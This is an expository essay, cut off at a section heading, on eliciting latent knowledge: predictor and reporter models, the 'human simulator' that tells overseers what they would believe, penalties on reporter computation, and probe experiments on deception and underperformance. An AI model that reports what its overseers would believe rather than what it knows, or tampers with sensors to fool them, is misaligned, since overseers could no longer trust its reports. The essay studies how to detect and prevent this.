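# Whether a reporter that does its own reasoning still reveals what a predictor knows

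## What a reporter is, and why its own reasoning matters

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of finding out what an AI system has worked out about the world when its ordinary output doesn't include it. Work on the problem usually involves a predictor, which is the model whose knowledge people want to learn, and a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. The reporter can be a second model or an extra part attached to the predictor.

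That internal state consists of activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to people. It presents a language model that turns another model's activations into written explanations, so reporters are no longer only a thought experiment.

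A reporter that can reason may take a few facts from the predictor and infer a conclusion the predictor never computed. Its answer could then be correct and useful but still be poor evidence of what the predictor knew.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. In their story, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of this system is a predictor, which takes camera footage of the room and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches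 for the actions whose predicted video looks best.

People judge only the video, so they could be fooled by a complicated sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all, and partly because having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system seems a bad position to be in.

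They wanted to ask the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, then its computation must have taken the tampering into account somewhere. This is loosely what people mean when they say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues pictured the predictor working in two stages, one that figures out what is going on and one that turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output attached to the first stage. People train it on situations simple enough that they are confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer correctly where they cannot judge.

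That training could produce at least two quite different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on other variables. They argued that a training method should work at least in this easy case, though they did not think real models are this tidy.

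The reporter they wanted is the direct translator. Suppose the human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has no such variable. It has one for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The direct translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and picks the human value that matches. (Even here the reporter does a little work of its own.)

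The human simulator extracts only the video and the actions from the predictor's state, then runs a copy of human reasoning to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. When a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

The two reporters give the same answers on the training questions, because people chose questions they could get right. Both therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the training data don't favour either one. If people do make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator has the lower loss, since it reproduces those mistakes. ARC's announcement of the work described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for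 getting models to generalise to stronger oversight than they met in training, still uses the names of these two reporters to explain the problem.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of the worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. Under one theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn the pattern in them, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of conditions becomes an evaluation simulator. The other theorem covers an evaluator that never errs in training but would err somewhere else. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents *may* then still produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it does not cover methods that favour one reporter over another based on what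 they find inside the model.

Looking inside a reporter is attractive partly because the two reporters seem to work so differently. The direct translator mostly reuses what the predictor has already inferred, while the human simulator starts from the video and does much of the inference itself. This difference gave ARC the idea of a computation penalty, which means penalizing a reporter during training for the computation it does. But a reporter's own reasoning doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, as a small change to the story shows.

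### The diamond and the walls

Suppose the predictor's state contains the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls, but nothing that represents whether the diamond is inside the vault. If the owner asks whether it is inside, the reporter has to work out the answer by comparing the diamond's coordinates with the walls'. For a box-shaped vault, this takes six comparisons, two in each dimension. This is added inference, because the reporter has reached a conclusion that the predictor had not computed.

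Most people would still want to say that the predictor knew. A reporter that declined to make the comparisons would be of little use to the owner. Yet once a reporter may do six comparisons, it is hard to say why it may not do six thousand, or where it ought to stop. A rough scale helps, running from almost no work by the reporter to almost no help from the predictor:

- Looking up a value. The owner asks where the diamond is, and the reporter finds the position in the predictor's state and puts it into words.
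- Combining two values. The owner asks whether the diamond is inside, and the reporter compares its position with the walls.
- A long chain of deduction. A thief has dropped an encrypted note in view of the camera, and the predictor's state contains every character of it. Given enough computing time, a reporter breaks the cipher and announces where the thief is going next. Every character it used came from the predictor, but hardly anyone would say that the predictor knew the thief's plans.
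- Reasoning that barely uses the predictor. The reporter takes the video and the actions, which it could have had without any predictor, and works out the rest from its own understanding of vaults and thieves.

The human simulator belongs at the far end. One symptom, which Christiano and colleagues noticed, is that it would still give sensible answers if someone changed most of the predictor's net but left alone the parts that represent the video and the actions. A direct translator would start producing gibberish after the same change, because it relies on particular parts of the predictor having particular meanings. A different reporter at the far end could be better than any human at working out what happened, and right about the diamond more often than the predictor is.

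There are no sharp boundaries between these steps. Most adults can recall 7 × 8 at once, need a minute to calculate 43 × 67, and would need a very long time to factor a number of several hundred digits. The point where recall gives way to calculation depends on who is calculating. Abram Demski's notion of L-knowledge is an attempt to put a number on the cut-off. It measures how much work a reporter may do before a fact no longer counts as something the predictor knows.

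The amount of work a reporter does is an imperfect guide to how much inference it adds. A reporter might read only the predictor's earliest activations and then repeat all of the predictor's later computation. That is a lot of work, but it adds no inference because the predictor had already reached the same conclusions. Making six comparisons, by contrast, produces something new with little computation. Placing an answer on the scale requires knowing both what the reporter did and what the predictor had already done.

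### ARC's criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues did not define knowledge. They describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which the training would produce a reporter that gives a bad answer although the model knew better. They thought they could do without a definition because the breaker only needs to find a case too clear to argue about.

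An appendix lists what makes a case clear. The question has to be about something definite in the world, Z, whose effects people roughly understand. The right answer has to be very different from the one the reporter gave, and the AI has to understand how people use the relevant words. Z also has to matter to the AI's task, so that the best output would have been different if Z had been.

The remaining conditions concern the model's internals. Some feature of its computation must track Z robustly, and this tracking must be part of the reason the model achieves a lower loss. On the particular input in dispute, the feature must also make the model's output score better in the real world than it would in a world where the reporter's wrong answer was right. Suppose an intruder freezes the camera's picture. A predictor with a feature that tracks the freeze will forecast a still image, while one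 without it will forecast people moving. The first predictor has a lower loss because of the feature, which is a good reason to say it knew the picture was frozen.

We ask that the feature help because activations can contain information that plays no part in what a model does. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), a study of a model that repeats a block of its own layers to reason for longer, treats a probe's success as evidence that information is accessible, but not that the model uses it. It cites earlier experiments in which probes recovered properties that a model's task did not require.

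Other definitions drop the condition of use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model knows a variable at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations there. A linear observer may use only a weighted sum of the activations. This definition is much easier to measure than ARC's criteria, and it strictly limits how much the observer may compute. Oddly, it also allows a model to know the diamond's position perfectly but know only imperfectly whether the diamond is inside the walls. Suppose the activations held just three numbers, the diamond's position *d* and the walls' positions *a* and *b*, all along a single dimension. A linear observer could recover *d* perfectly. But the diamond is inside only if *a* < *d* and *d* < *b*, and while one weighted sum with a cut-off can test either inequality, no single one can test both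 for every placement of the walls.

ARC's criteria contain no such cap, so they leave open whether two stored positions, plus a comparison that the predictor never made, count as "a feature of the computation". The encrypted note is an easier case. The decoded message is, in a very generous sense, a function of the predictor's activations, but it did nothing to improve the predicted video, so the condition of use rules it out.

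The same condition also causes trouble if the thief puts a perfect picture of the room in front of the camera. Nothing behind the picture then affects the video, so keeping track of the diamond no longer lowers the predictor's loss on that footage. Read strictly, the criteria would not credit the predictor with knowing what happened to the diamond, which is what the owner wants to ask about. One can reply that the feature that tracks the diamond still lowers the loss on plenty of other footage, but this helps less with the condition about the particular input than with the general one.

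Christiano and colleagues would probably not be much troubled by this, since they offer the criteria as evidence of knowledge, not as a definition of it. They state that the conditions are not necessary for knowledge and that they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary case. They also allow that a model might meet every condition and still, intuitively, not have known. They leave the final decision to human judgment. They wanted the list in order to find cases where the predictor plainly knew something and the reporter still gave a wrong answer. But when a reporter does its own reasoning, the difficulty is often that it gives a right answer and it is unclear whether the predictor knew it.

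### Truth, knowledge and trust

There are three separate questions to ask about a reporter's answer: whether it is true, whether the predictor knew it, and whether people can trust the reporter to give it. Even if the answer is true, the predictor may not have known it, or people may not be able to rely on the reporter to give it.

Friedl and colleagues separate truth from honesty with the example of a football referee. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the speaker's own best guess. A referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call, but he is still honest. So is a referee who overrules a correct report and disallows a good goal because he wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes. A predictor can likewise be wrong because it has poor evidence or a poor model of the world. In either case, a perfect direct translator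 would pass on the mistake, and the owner would hear a false answer about the diamond that accurately reports what the predictor believes.

Their framework has a single agent that both holds the beliefs and gives the answers. A predictor with a separate reporter splits these roles, and if the reporter reasons, it may reach conclusions of its own, which it could report honestly or dishonestly. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, and they set aside differences in computing power. An agent that has the positions of the diamond and the walls therefore already believes that the diamond is inside. It would also believe whatever the encrypted note says, provided its model and observations determine the contents. The assumption is reasonable for their theorems, but it rules out an agent that has the premises and hasn't yet drawn the conclusion.

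Which question matters most depends on why someone is asking. An owner who only wants to find the diamond needs only a true answer, whichever model did the reasoning. Someone investigating whether the theft was already represented in the SmartVault's computation when it chose its plan needs to know what the predictor knew, and the reporter's own deduction could mislead them badly. Anyone who means to rely on an answer they cannot check needs a reason to trust the reporter, and a long record of correct answers may not be enough, because the human simulator would also have had a perfect record until the thief left a good enough fake.

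## ARC's proposal to penalize a reporter's computation

A training method that looks only at answers cannot choose between two reporters that give the same ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a regularizer to the training loss, meaning a term that depends on the reporter's structure or on how much it computes. Training would then minimize

*L* = *E* + λ*R*

where *E* is the reporter's error on the training questions, *R* is the penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. (Their example code sets λ to 0.1.)

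If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same *E*. Their losses then differ only by λ times the difference in their penalties, so for any positive λ, the direct translator has the smaller loss if its penalty is even slightly smaller. If some questions are mislabelled, the human simulator has a lower *E*, and the penalty would have to outweigh that difference. Christiano and colleagues mostly set that case aside because they thought a method that reliably found the direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few errors.

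A computation penalty is meant to discourage a reporter from learning to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), treats the human simulator as just one example of such a reporter. A reporter of this kind learns its reasoning from questions people can answer, so there is little reason to expect it to handle questions they can't. But an honest reporter also needs computation, sometimes more than one that reasons on its own.

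### Penalizing complexity

The simplest version penalizes the length of the reporter's description. In ARC's example code, *R* is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, with its concepts and the relationships among them, plus a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator needs something more like a dictionary that lists where to find each human concept in the predictor's state.

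The direct translator's advantage should grow if people train a separate reporter for each narrow question. A direct translator that reports only the location of diamonds needs very few dictionary entries, while a simulator still needs most of the human model. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because people could train a general reporter to agree with it.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size, but the dictionary grows as the predictor reasons in finer detail. If the question is how many people are in a room, the entry for "person" might be fairly short for a predictor that reasons about solid bodies, longer for one that reasons about molecules, and longer still for one that reasons about atoms or fields. Eventually a single entry could take more space than the entire human model. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this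 example isn't very realistic and that the growth can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they thought other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

They also worked through a simpler case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or sit still. To recognise an object, the translator must store its full pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the complexity penalty favours the simulator.

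### Penalizing computation time

Even a short program can take a long time to run. *R* could instead be the time the reporter takes to answer, since the human simulator has to do inference across the human model for even one simple question.

At first, this idea also seems to fail when the predictor is large. Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where answering almost any question might require looking at a great many. Suppose, with other numbers invented for illustration, that the translator looks at one node in every thousand, using one operation for each, and the human simulator always needs 10⁹ operations. The two need the same amount of computation when the predictor has 10⁹ × 1,000 = 10¹² nodes. The penalty favors the translator below that size and the simulator above it.

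| Nodes in the predictor | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations | Cheaper reporter | Extra unknowns that make the translator cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Translator | 0 |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither | 1 |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Simulator | 4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | Simulator | 10 |

The last column drops the assumption that the simulator uses a fixed amount of computation. That assumption is the weak point of the objection. Nobody can do exact inference in a rich model of the world, so a human simulator has to approximate, and it gets better answers by computing for longer. The time penalty covers only the reporter's operations, so the translator can reuse the predictor's inference without penalty.

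Suppose the answers to the training questions depend on several yes-or-no unknowns that the predictor has already resolved, and the simulator has to try every combination. Each unknown doubles the number of operations the simulator needs. With a predictor of 10¹³ nodes, four unknowns raise that number to 1.6 × 10¹⁰, more than the translator's 10¹⁰. If the predictor were a hundred times larger, six more unknowns would again make the simulator need more operations than the translator.

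The simulator could instead skip the search and get some questions wrong. Let *E* be the share of wrong answers and λ be 10⁻¹² per operation. With 10¹³ nodes, the translator's penalty is 0.01 and the simulator's is 0.001. The translator therefore has the lower total loss if it makes no errors and the simulator gets more than 0.9% of the questions wrong.

The proposal depends on training questions that require a lot of computation from the simulator and little from anything that reads the predictor's state, but that people can still label correctly. The training set may not contain such questions. People have to be confident of the answers, which tends to select questions that human-style inference can answer with little computation. Extremely hard problems don't help either, since neither reporter could break a good cipher, for example. The proposal also requires that no other shortcut save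 the simulator more time than translating would.

Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. Penalizing computation time may work better than penalizing complexity, partly because it seems possible to keep making inference problems harder, while the best human understanding of the world may have some maximum size.

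Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He argued that a strong enough time penalty favours neither reporter, because the fastest way to answer the training questions is a lookup table of stored answers, which is useless on new questions. A weaker penalty still rewards shortcuts. For example, a model might learn how balls bounce around a box from examples in which balls mostly hit their close neighbours. It can save time by checking only neighbours for collisions, but it then fails once the balls start to mix.

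Penalizing complexity as well would count against a giant table, but it brings back the first counterexample, in which the translator is much more complex than the simulator. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* likewise says that "without very careful adjustment", the human simulator could still win. Some ways of measuring time do penalize large tables. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested counting the length of the wires in a physical circuit, so that a larger table takes longer to consult. Hubinger thought that moving towards speed would probably make systems safer, though they might perform less well.

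### Penalizing what the reporter reads

The time penalty ignores which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. The predictor computes the predicted video last, "downstream" of its other variables. A reporter that needs the video to answer a question about the diamond is suspicious, because the predictor computes what happens to the diamond earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed letting the reporter choose which activations to read and penalizing it for all the computation the predictor did to produce them.

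On its own, a penalty for reading the predictor's variables is easy to avoid. The predictor computes everything else from its earliest variables, which are the actions, the opening footage and, if it is probabilistic, its random draws. If the reporter's own computation were not penalized, it could read only those variables, with almost no penalty, and re-derive all the later results itself. It could even re-derive the video and then simulate a human watching it.

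So the proposal needs the time penalty as well. The total computation counted for an answer is the predictor's computation up to the activations the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. Repeating part of the predictor's work then adds about as much to this total as reading the result. ARC's example code gives the reporter only the early variables and penalizes the time it takes, so the reporter has to recompute any later variables it uses.

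Unlike the previous proposal, this one also counts the predictor's inference toward the translator's computation, but the translator should need less of that inference than the human simulator does. Suppose a thief takes the diamond in minute 5 of an hour-long prediction and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips in minute 50. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can report that the diamond is gone using only the first five minutes of the prediction. The human simulator needs the rest of the footage to determine whether a viewer would notice.

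The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Just after the tampering, it is not yet settled whether the thief will take the diamond, but it is already clear that the viewer will go on believing it is there. The translator has to wait until the diamond's fate is settled. A worse reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will think so. If this rule ever saves time in training without producing a wrong answer, the penalty favours it. The larger the predictor, the more computation each further step takes, so the more it is worth searching for a way to stop early.

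### Limiting the number of activations

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One family of winners, which included proposals from Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Hilton, restricted how much of the predictor a reporter could see. Some penalized the reporter for every variable it used. Others trained a second model, a "reconstructor", to recover the video from the same activations the reporter saw, and penalized the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. Other designs made the reporter do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor, or trained many reporters on random subsets of the activations.

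ARC's replies depended on who or what picks the activations. If the reporter picks them itself for each case, the careful thief is a problem again. One variable indicating that the camera is now playing a recording of the diamond may be enough to tell what a viewer will believe, while finding the real diamond takes many more variables. Penalizing the reporter for a successful reconstruction has the same problem, because on some inputs the activations with the lowest penalty will reveal what the human believes instead of the truth.

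The designers could instead fix a small set of activations for the translator to read for each question. This works if the predictor stores each kind of fact in a regular place, as a grid simulation does. But a predictor might store a list of sentences in some internal language, in whatever order it happened to produce them. The fate of the diamond could then be anywhere on the list, and a translator limited to fixed positions would often miss it. Letting the translator search the list would mean letting it choose its activations again.

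Hiding activations at random fails if honest answers need far more activations than simulated ones. Suppose, for example, that the translator needs 10¹⁰ activations, the simulator needs a different million, and each fails if any activation it needs is hidden. If we hide each activation with a probability of one in 10¹⁰, the translator still works about 37% of the time, while the simulator fails only about once in 10,000 times. Hiding more activations would make the simulator fail more often, but the translator would then fail almost every time.

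Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would see. ARC replied that the most compact summary might be a record of what a human would believe, since that leaves out everything that means nothing to a human. It wasn't clear that such a summary could be computed efficiently, and ARC expected that in practice a compressor would translate the predictor's knowledge in some places and simulate a human in others. Other entries used the reporter to define changes to the predictor's state, or looked for signs of a human model inside the reporter. ARC thought a scrambled simulator could hide those signs.

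### What ARC still thought promising

Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail, and they didn't estimate how likely each failure was. They still thought the time and downstream penalties gave translation a real advantage, and they suggested several ways to build on that advantage.

The penalties might be enough even if the reporter with the lowest loss is dishonest, as long as it contains a working translator. The reporter that beats the downstream penalty may well contain one, since it translates when it has to and takes a dishonest shortcut when it can. If people could separate the two parts, they could keep the translator and discard the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues hoped to do this by having people, with help from AI, learn to play the training game themselves. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could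 improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to have this two-part structure.

Christiano and colleagues also wanted to compare a reporter's answers across different inputs. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator would report tampering only in the first, which would look odd to someone who saw both answers. To avoid this, it would have to consider many other inputs before answering, and the time penalty would penalize that extra computation. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, and that it would sometimes require little computation, but they were far from certain.

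If ARC had to use a powerful system at short notice, it would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then have to detect a given problem. The argument fails if training rewards some reporters for giving alarming answers.

Even if the penalty did select the direct translator, it wouldn't show whether the predictor knew a particular answer, because it only compares reporters with one another. In the table above, a translator with a lower penalty than the other reporters may still perform ten billion operations, which is easily enough to deduce something the predictor never did. Ruling that out requires an absolute limit on the reporter's computation, which Demski's measure provides.

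### Evidence from later experiments

Later experiments bear on these proposals only indirectly, because they restrict a reporter's design in advance instead of penalizing its computation during training. The closest one tests reading from earlier in a model's computation. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In an addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct for Bob only if its first digit is one too high.

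The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts alone. On those prompts, the right answer matches what the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to track either one. This reproduces ARC's ambiguity on a small scale. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer where a probe's score above chance reaches at least 95% of the best layer's. With this rule, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob. The late layers still contained the truth, since a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could read it from the final layer almost as well as on Alice's prompts. But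 late layers also seem to contain the model's output, which fits the training data just as well as the truth does, much as ARC feared the predicted video would.

This is encouraging for reading upstream, but the setting is favorable. Fine-tuning taught the model to make Bob's errors, perhaps on top of knowledge that it computes anyway. A linear probe also has almost no capacity to simulate a human by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about reporters that could.

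Reading too early also has a drawback. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) found that probes for a model's preferences did worse on average in the first half of the layers than in the second. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) tested how well activations copied from one run could restore an answer in another. Copying from a run about the same fact, rather than a different fact of the same type, gave an advantage of only 0.02 at 40–50% of the model's depth but 0.80 in the final quarter. These late activations are the most involved in producing the answer, right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that the truth is missing earlier. But it suggests that heavily penalizing the use of late layers could cut a reporter off from much of what determines the model's behaviour.

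Restricting a probe within a single layer can also help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) limited a linear probe to selected components of the activations. Its AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on a new test of deception about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on a test of deliberate underperformance. All the results come from one layer of one model.

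Giving probes more capacity has had mixed results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that letting probes use simple products of activations did not consistently improve their detection of deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that in the worst case a larger probe only memorizes more. If the trigger for the bad behaviour is practically indistinguishable from a random function, no efficient probe can beat guessing on new inputs. Penalizing a probe's size or time would not help with such a trigger, since a small probe would fail on it too. Larger probes may do better with simpler triggers.

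Current practice is moving towards larger reporters anyway. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, compares linear probes with several more powerful designs, up to a small transformer that reads activations across many words and layers. Such a transformer can do far more of its own inference than a linear probe can.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on examples with different levels of oversight quality, telling it which level applies, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would give. This method does not penalize the reporter's computation. ARC had considered similar proposals in 2022 and worried that a model might just learn how people produced the data at each level, and behave badly when asked for a level that never occurred in training.

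## Demski's measure of how much work a reporter may do

A computation penalty favours reporters that compute less, but it sets no upper limit. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed a limit in March 2022. ARC's standard requires a method that works in every case anyone can describe. This worried Demski because in one such case, translating from the predictor's terms into human ones takes an enormous amount of computation. Training can only search among reporters up to some size, so if translation could be arbitrarily hard, nobody could rely on training to find the right reporter. Demski wanted an argument that translation can't be that hard. The difficulty depends on what the reporter has to translate, which depends on what counts as knowledge.

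Demski considered three standards for what counts as the predictor's knowledge, which he called levels and numbered by difficulty. At level 3, the predictor knows everything that its internal state gives evidence for. At level 2, it knows only what someone could work out from that state with limited computation. Level 1 also requires the predictor to know that it knows.

### Everything the state gives evidence for

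Level 3 comes from Demski's earlier *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), which borrows a definition of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For Nozick, people know something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

Demski tried this on a row of dominoes. A predictor sees the first domino tip over, knows that nothing will interrupt the chain, and expects the last one to fall. Most people would say it knows this. But if someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because its evidence would be the same. On this reading of Nozick's test, the predictor didn't know that the last domino would fall. Demski therefore replaced the imagined intervention with a conditional probability, which is how often the predictor expects the last domino to fall among the cases where it stays up. Nozick's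 last two conditions then become a correlation between belief and fact.

Nobody can read a predictor's beliefs directly, so Demski imagined a probability distribution that covers both the outside world and the predictor's whole computation. To answer a question *X*, the reporter would calculate

P(*X* | trace)

where the trace is the complete record of what the predictor computed. One version uses the probabilities a human would reach after studying the trace for as long as they liked. Demski admitted that this was a bit absurd as a plan, since people who knew how to read the predictor would already be doing it. But he argued that nobody could rationally trust a reporter that did better, because any good reason to trust it would also have occurred to the human.

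The dominoes also show the problem with level 3. Suppose the trace records only how someone set them up, and the predictor never worked out what would happen next. P(*X* | trace) still gives the answer, because an ideal calculation takes every consequence into account. It would even give the contents of the encrypted note that the thief dropped in front of the camera. Demski wanted to include only the consequences that the predictor had drawn, but he didn't know how to state that restriction.

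### L-knowledge

Level 2 is based on the idea that knowing something means being computationally close to a version of yourself that could report it. Demski's provisional definition requires that a suitable program exist that reads the trace and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can decide the question in this situation. If it can, the second bit gives the yes-or-no answer.

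Let *K* be the program's length in bits and *T* the number of steps it takes. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer in a given situation if some program outputs "can decide" there and

*K* + log *T* < *L*

The program may decline to answer as often as it likes, but it has to be right whenever it does answer.

With logarithms in base 2, *K* + log *T* is the logarithm of 2^*K* × *T*, and 2^*K* × *T* is roughly the work of trying every program of length *K* for *T* steps each. *L* therefore limits the work of finding a program by blind search as well as the work of running it. Doubling the running time adds the same amount to the total as one extra bit of length, so the measure allows very long running times. A translator's running time of ten billion operations adds only about 33 to the total, about as much as four characters of program text. *L* limits the number of questions more strictly.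 Fewer than 2^*L* programs are shorter than *L* bits, so the predictor can have L-knowledge of fewer than 2^*L* different facts.

The first output bit lets the program decline to answer. If it had to answer in every situation, a predictor that can locate the diamond by day but not by night would never count as knowing where it is. Whenever the program does answer, it must be right. This rules out two very short programs, one that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no". One of them is bound to be right in any given situation, so if the program only had to be right in the situation at hand, everything would count as known.

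Demski noticed that one trick still works. A program can output "can decide" in exactly one situation that it recognizes, and then give a stored answer. It is right whenever it answers, but only because its author wrote the answer in. The program needs some length and time to recognize the situation. For example, it generally needs around 20 bits to pick out one situation from about a million, plus whatever it needs to read the trace. For each situation there is therefore some value of *L* above which every fact about it counts as known. One commenter doubted that any useful *L* would stay below that value for programs of realistic size.

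The definition also requires the program to be right every time it answers. A program that is right 95% of the time does not meet it, though Demski mentioned that a relaxed version could allow some errors. Experiments on real models would need the relaxed version, because probes are rarely perfect.

### Scoring a question

A later post, written for a research training program called SERI MATS, gives a small example. A program of length 6 takes 8 steps to determine whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Using a base-2 logarithm, its score is 6 + log 8 = 6 + 3 = 9. Because the inequality is strict, this program establishes L-knowledge for any *L* above 9, but not for *L* = 9. The question's score is the lowest that any valid program achieves, so 9 is only an upper bound. A program of length 4 that took 16 steps would lower the bound to 8.

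Many questions depend on the answers to others. To determine whether the diamond is inside the vault, a program might find the diamond, find the walls, and compare their positions. With invented numbers, and ignoring the code that joins the parts:

| Part of the program | Length | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the diamond | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Find the walls | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Compare the positions | 4 | 8 | 7 |
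| Whole program | 15 | 32 | 20 |

Adding the three scores gives 25, a valid but loose upper bound. Adding the lengths and the steps separately gives 15 + log 32 = 20, so the predictor has L-knowledge of the answer for any *L* above 20. The real score could be even lower, since a better program might share work between the parts or find a shortcut. People can sometimes calculate a bound like this without looking inside the predictor, by breaking a question into parts that each need only a simple lookup.

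The SERI MATS post changes Demski's definition only by not counting the work of computing whatever the predictor represents explicitly. If the predictor explicitly represents the positions of the diamond and the walls, only the work of comparing them counts, and the bound falls to 7. Leaving out work in this way can make a large difference. For example, adding up all the primes below 100,000 is a long calculation, but it is much shorter for somebody who already knows the total for those below 99,000.

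This change brings the score closer to measuring only the inference that the reporter adds. Demski's original score counts all the work of reading an answer out of the trace, including pure translation. If a predictor had worked out that the diamond is outside the vault but stored this conclusion in a very awkward form, the score would be high even though the reporter inferred nothing new. The revised score avoids this, but only if someone can already tell what the predictor represents explicitly.

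### The encrypted book

Demski used an example to explain what the limit is supposed to exclude. Someone owns a book that describes SuperSort, an imaginary algorithm that sorts a list faster than any real one could. If asked to speed up code that includes a sorting step, the owner can look up SuperSort and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to write it. Someone with an encrypted copy of the book would have to try something else. An observer with unlimited computation could get the same information from either copy, but the copies differ in what researchers call usable information, which is what an observer with limited means can extract.

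Suppose a program of 500 bits can read a fact out of the plain copy in 2²⁰ steps, so its score is 520. For the encrypted copy, suppose the program needs another 300 bits for a decryption routine and the key is 128 bits long. If the program contains the key, its score is 500 + 300 + 128 + 20 = 948. If it tries every key instead, it saves those 128 bits but takes up to 2¹²⁸ times as many steps, so its score is 500 + 300 + 148 = 948 again. If *L* is 600, only the owner of the plain copy knows how to write SuperSort.

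That is the result Demski wanted, but it depends on keeping *L* below 948. An honest translator for a complicated predictor could easily need a 5,000-bit dictionary. If *L* is high enough to allow that translator, the encrypted book also counts as known. The SERI MATS post says the exact formula isn't very important, provided that both length and time increase the score, but it is quite important in this example. The formula treats a long program as though someone had to find it by blind search, but training routinely finds models with millions of parameters without trying every combination. There is no comparable method for finding the key to a good cipher.

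A separate limit on running time would exclude the program that tries every key, but not the program that already contains the right key. To exclude the second program too, the definition would have to consider how anyone could find it. Demski recognized the general problem that a translator might be easy to run but intractable to find.

### Knowing that one knows

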